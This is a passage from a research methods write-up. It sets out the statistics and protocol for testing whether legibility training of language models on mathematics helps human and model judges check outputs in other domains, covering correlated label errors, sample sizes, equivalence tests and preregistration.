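### When judges share the labellers' mistakes

So far the judges' mistakes have had nothing to do with the labellers'. In practice both may believe the same false claim about economics. In this invented example, a quarter of the labels are wrong, and at first judges usually make the same mistakes as the labellers:

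| | Before legibility training | After legibility training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that match the label, where the label is right | 65% | 75% |
| Verdicts that match the label, where the label is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| Measured accuracy | 71.25% | 71.25% |
| True accuracy | 51.25% | 66.25% |

Clearer writing helps judges notice errors that the labellers missed, but the experiment counts those correct verdicts as mistakes, so a true gain of 15 points disappears. Conversely, writing that leads judges to repeat the labellers' mistakes would look like a gain. Retention can't cancel these distortions, because their size depends on which model wrote the outputs.

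The danger is greatest when a language model supplies the labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have given the same answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the errors of judge models on pairs of responses. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

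Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. Labels from a leading model might therefore be fairly safe to use with a small judge, though the experimenter would have to check this at each rung. Labellers should never also be judges, and the experimenter should plant errors in some outputs so that their labels don't depend on anyone's opinion.

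### How many judgements the comparisons need

The usual planning standard is an 80% chance of detecting a true difference (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If judges are right with probability $p_1$ for one model and $p_2$ for another, the number of independent judgements needed for each model is about

$$
n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}
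$$

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that judges are equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs and see equal numbers of each. Telling 70% accuracy from 75% takes about 1,250 judgements per model. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the same accuracies appear as 60% and 62.5%, and the number of judgements needed rises to about 5,950.

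Finding a fade means comparing two gains, which involves two models at each of two rungs. The random errors of all four measurements add up. Suppose the gain at one rung is 5 points, from 70% to 75%, and the correctness-only model also scores 70% at the next rung:

| True gain at the next rung | Judgements needed in each of the four cells |
|---|---|
| −5 points (the benefit reverses) | 650 |
| 0 points (it disappears) | 2,560 |
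| 1.5 points (it falls by 70%) | 5,190 |
| 3 points (it falls by 40%) | 15,800 |

Showing that the gain disappears takes about 10,000 judgements in total, four times as many as detecting the gain. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, keeping the same number per cell would reduce the power from 80% to 51%. Partial fades are probably the most likely kind, and they are even harder to detect. The case in the last row would take over 63,000 judgements.

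*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a blog post, gives another rule of thumb. For two rungs, the difference between their gains has twice the standard error of their average. If the gains are 5 and 3 points, the difference (2) is also half as large as the average (4). Its standard error is then four times as large relative to its size, so measuring it with the same relative precision takes 4², or 16, times as many judgements.

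Giving all the models the same tasks reduces these numbers somewhat. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between models' scores on each question, which partly cancels out variation in question difficulty. If judges' scores for two models' outputs on the same task correlate at 0.2, the number of judgements needed falls from 1,250 to about 1,000.

### Several judgements of one output

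Five judgements of one policy memo provide less information than judgements of five different memos, because a well-hidden error will fool several people. If $m$ judges assess each output and their errors have an average correlation $\rho$, the number of judgements has to rise by a factor called the *design effect*:

$$
\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho
$$

With five judges and a correlation of 0.2 the factor is 1.8, so 1,250 independent judgements become 2,250, spread over 450 outputs.

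Using several judges per output can still save money when labels are expensive. This table assumes a correlation of 0.2 and invented prices of $200 for a label and $20 for a judgement:

| Judges per output | Judgements | Outputs to label | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,250 | $275,000 |
| 3 | 1,750 | 583 | $152,000 |
| 5 | 2,250 | 450 | $135,000 |
| 10 | 3,500 | 350 | $140,000 |

For mathematics problems with an answer key, labels cost almost nothing and one judge per output is cheapest.

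However many judges assess an output, together they are worth at most $1/\rho$ independent ones, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6.

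Ignoring these correlations makes chance differences look real. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that treated every vote by ten judge models as independent with one that treated each pair of responses as a single observation. In 28% of samples from one set of questions, the first test found a significant difference and the second did not. Judgements can also be correlated because several outputs answer the same task. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole tasks, with all their outputs and judgements, and the analysis should allow for some judges being stricter than others.

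### Why a loss of significance does not locate a break

Suppose the measured gain is 5 points on natural-language proofs and 3 points on code, each with a standard error of 2. The gain on proofs is statistically significant (2.5 standard errors from zero) and the gain on code is not (1.5). But the difference between the gains is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8. Chance could easily produce that difference, so these results wouldn't show that the benefit stops at code.

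A 2005 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *the difference*, describes this mistake, which is still common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies that needed to compare a treatment's effects in males and females. The researchers tested the difference directly only 29% of the time. Most of the others noted only that the effect was significant in one sex and not in the other.

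Without a direct comparison between rungs, it would be hard to avoid mistaking a nonsignificant result for a vanished gain. If the true gain were the same at all five rungs and the experiment had 80% power at each, the chance of a significant result at every rung would be only 0.8⁵, or 33%. About two times out of three, the gain would seem to vanish at one or more rungs.

Comparing each rung with the next takes four tests, and with a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm could approach 20%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of the four p-values with 5%/4, the next with 5%/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

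### A trend, a step or a bump

The gains from mathematical training in the first table are 12, 9, 7, 3 and 1 points. With 1,250 judgements of each model at each rung, the standard error is about 1.8 points for each gain and about 2.5 for the difference between neighbouring gains. The falls between neighbours are 3, 2, 4 and 2 points, none of which is significant. But the average gain is 8.5 points higher at the top two rungs than at the bottom two, with a standard error of 1.8. The experiment would therefore show clearly that the gain declines, but not between which rungs.

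The shape of the decline is just as uncertain. A straight line that falls by 2.8 points per rung comes within 0.6 points of every gain. A step, with 9.3 points at the top three rungs and 2 points at the bottom two, misses by up to 2.7 points. The line fits better, but the standard errors are large enough that chance alone would often produce misses as large as the step's. About 4,000 judgements per model at each rung would reduce the standard error to roughly one point, and misses that large would then make the step look unlikely.

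A deeper problem, which more judgements can't solve, is that the rungs have an order but no measured distances. The line is drawn as if code were as far from scientific argument as proofs are from code. If scientific argument is much harder to check than code, a sharp drop between them could be part of a gradual trend. As long as the gains fall at every rung, some choice of spacing will put them on a straight line. Hiding software tests from judges is a better way to study the shape of the decline, because the experimenter can set as many levels as needed and measure how many wrong programs each set of tests catches.

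The curve might also rise somewhere. If the gains were 12, 7, 9, 3 and 1, the bump at code could be chance, or it could mean that code should come before natural-language proofs in the order. Fitting a flexible curve wouldn't help to decide between these explanations, because a curve with five adjustable parameters can pass exactly through any five gains.

A decline at every step is better evidence than a decline at any one step. If all five true gains were equal, the measured gains would fall at every step only one time in 120. If four orderings of the domains were defensible and the experimenter could pick any of them after seeing the results, the chance would rise to one in 30.

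### Showing that a gain is too small to matter

A non-significant gain may only mean there were too few judgements. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, reviewed 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None came with a preset limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

An *equivalence test* asks whether the gain is small enough to ignore. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains a common version that uses two one-sided tests. The experimenter first chooses the smallest gain that would matter, for example 5 points. If the 90% interval for the gain lies entirely between −5 and 5, the test has ruled out every effect that large. The interval can lead to several conclusions:

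| 90% interval for the gain | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 6 to 10 points | The gain is large enough to matter |
| 1 to 4 points | There is a gain, but it is too small to matter |
| −2 to 3 points | Any gain is too small to matter |
| −1 to 8 points | Undecided |

The experimenter must choose the 5 points before seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) worked out afterwards which effects its data could exclude, which it acknowledges is weaker than a true equivalence test. One of its intervals was so wide that the paper calls the result inconclusive rather than evidence of no effect.

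If the true gain is zero and judges are right 70% of the time, an equivalence test with limits of ±5 points needs about 1,440 judgements per model for 80% power. Singh's formula gives about 1,040, which provides only about 60% power because the confidence interval has to lie between both limits. If the aim is only to show that the gain is below 5 points, even if it is negative, 1,040 is enough.

That one-sided question is usually the relevant one for a fade, and answering it takes more judgements as the true gain approaches the limit. A true gain of 1 point, as on policy analysis in the first table, requires about 1,600 judgements per model, while a gain of 3 points, as on scientific argument, requires about 6,300.

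### Ceilings and floors

If judges already assess 97% of the correctness-only model's outputs correctly, legibility training can't raise their accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. The opposite problem occurs when a task is so hard that judges are guessing no matter which model wrote the output.

The effect is gradual, so it matters well before judges reach 100%. Under the signal detection model, an improvement that raises balanced accuracy from 60% to 70% would raise it from 90% to only 94%. The judges' ability to separate correct from incorrect outputs improves equally in both cases, but the gain in accuracy falls from 10 points to 4.

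The experimenter should therefore include the correctness-only model in the pilot that sets the time limits, and aim to keep judges' accuracy on its outputs between about 60% and 80%. They should also report the gain on the signal detection scale. If the gain shrinks in percentage points but not on that scale, a ceiling is a likely explanation. Retention also offers some protection, since a ceiling limits both of the gains it compares.

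### Deciding the analysis in advance

An experimenter who waits until after seeing the results to define a fade, order the rungs and choose a scale can find a fade almost anywhere. Data Colada suspects that this kind of flexibility is the main reason so many small studies seem to find that one factor changes another's effect.

Scoring choices can affect results more than the effect under study. In a small test by Singh, changing the rule for extracting final answers from the same model text raised measured accuracy on grade-school problems from 23.2% to 56.6%. On the ladder, a similar choice might be how to score a judge who says "unsure" or rejects a flawed memo for the wrong reason.

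The experimenter can use the pilot to estimate label noise, judges' typical accuracy and the correlation between judges. The experimenter should then publish the definitions, limits, sample sizes, scoring rules and reasons for excluding judges before the main test begins. They should not respond to a nearly significant result by adding judgements, and they should record the date and reason for any later change.

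### A compact protocol

The full experiment could run as follows:

| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Models | A starting model that already follows instructions; a correctness-only model and a legibility-trained model, both trained on the same mathematics; where labels allow, another legibility-trained model for each other rung |
| Rungs | New mathematics problems, natural-language proofs, code with partial tests, scientific arguments for set claims, and the factual claims and inferences in policy analyses; formal proofs separately |
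| Judges | People with and without training in the subject, and small models other than the verifier used in training |
| Labels | Answer keys plus expert checks of the reasoning for mathematics, expert panels for proofs, a large hidden test suite for code, and planted flaws plus expert panels for science and policy; a second panel estimates the noise for each model |
| Controls | Tasks matched on the starting model's success rate, two control domains, natural errors reported separately, and two checks of the measurement itself |
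| Size | About 1,600 independent judgements per model at each rung, with more where labels are noisy |
| Analysis | Gains and retention with intervals, a 5-point limit, and every defensible order of the rungs |

Two checks on the measurement follow a method from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). In the first, judges assess two batches of outputs from the same model as if they came from different models, and the measured gain should be close to zero. In the second, the experimenter makes some outputs harder to check in a known way, for example by deleting intermediate results, and judges' accuracy should fall.

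Three models for mathematics and four at each of the other rungs give 19 combinations of model and rung, and about 30,000 independent judgements for each group of judges. That is enough to detect a gain of about 4.4 points at a single rung, but not to reliably locate a partial drop in the gain between two neighbouring rungs.

The result that would count most against transfer is a failure on natural-language proofs, the rung closest to the training problems. It would have three parts:

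1. On new mathematics problems, the whole interval for the gain lies above 5 points, so the legibility training worked.
2. On natural-language proofs, the interval for the gain from training in the domain also lies above 5 points, so there was something to gain.
3. On the same proofs, the interval for the gain from training on mathematics lies below 5 points.

If the training didn't work on mathematics, the experiment can't measure transfer. If training on proofs didn't help either, the problem may be the judges, the labels or the task. The same three conditions apply to code, science and policy. A model that met the third condition only on scientific argument and policy analysis would have learned something that carries over to other domains, but not as far as those two.
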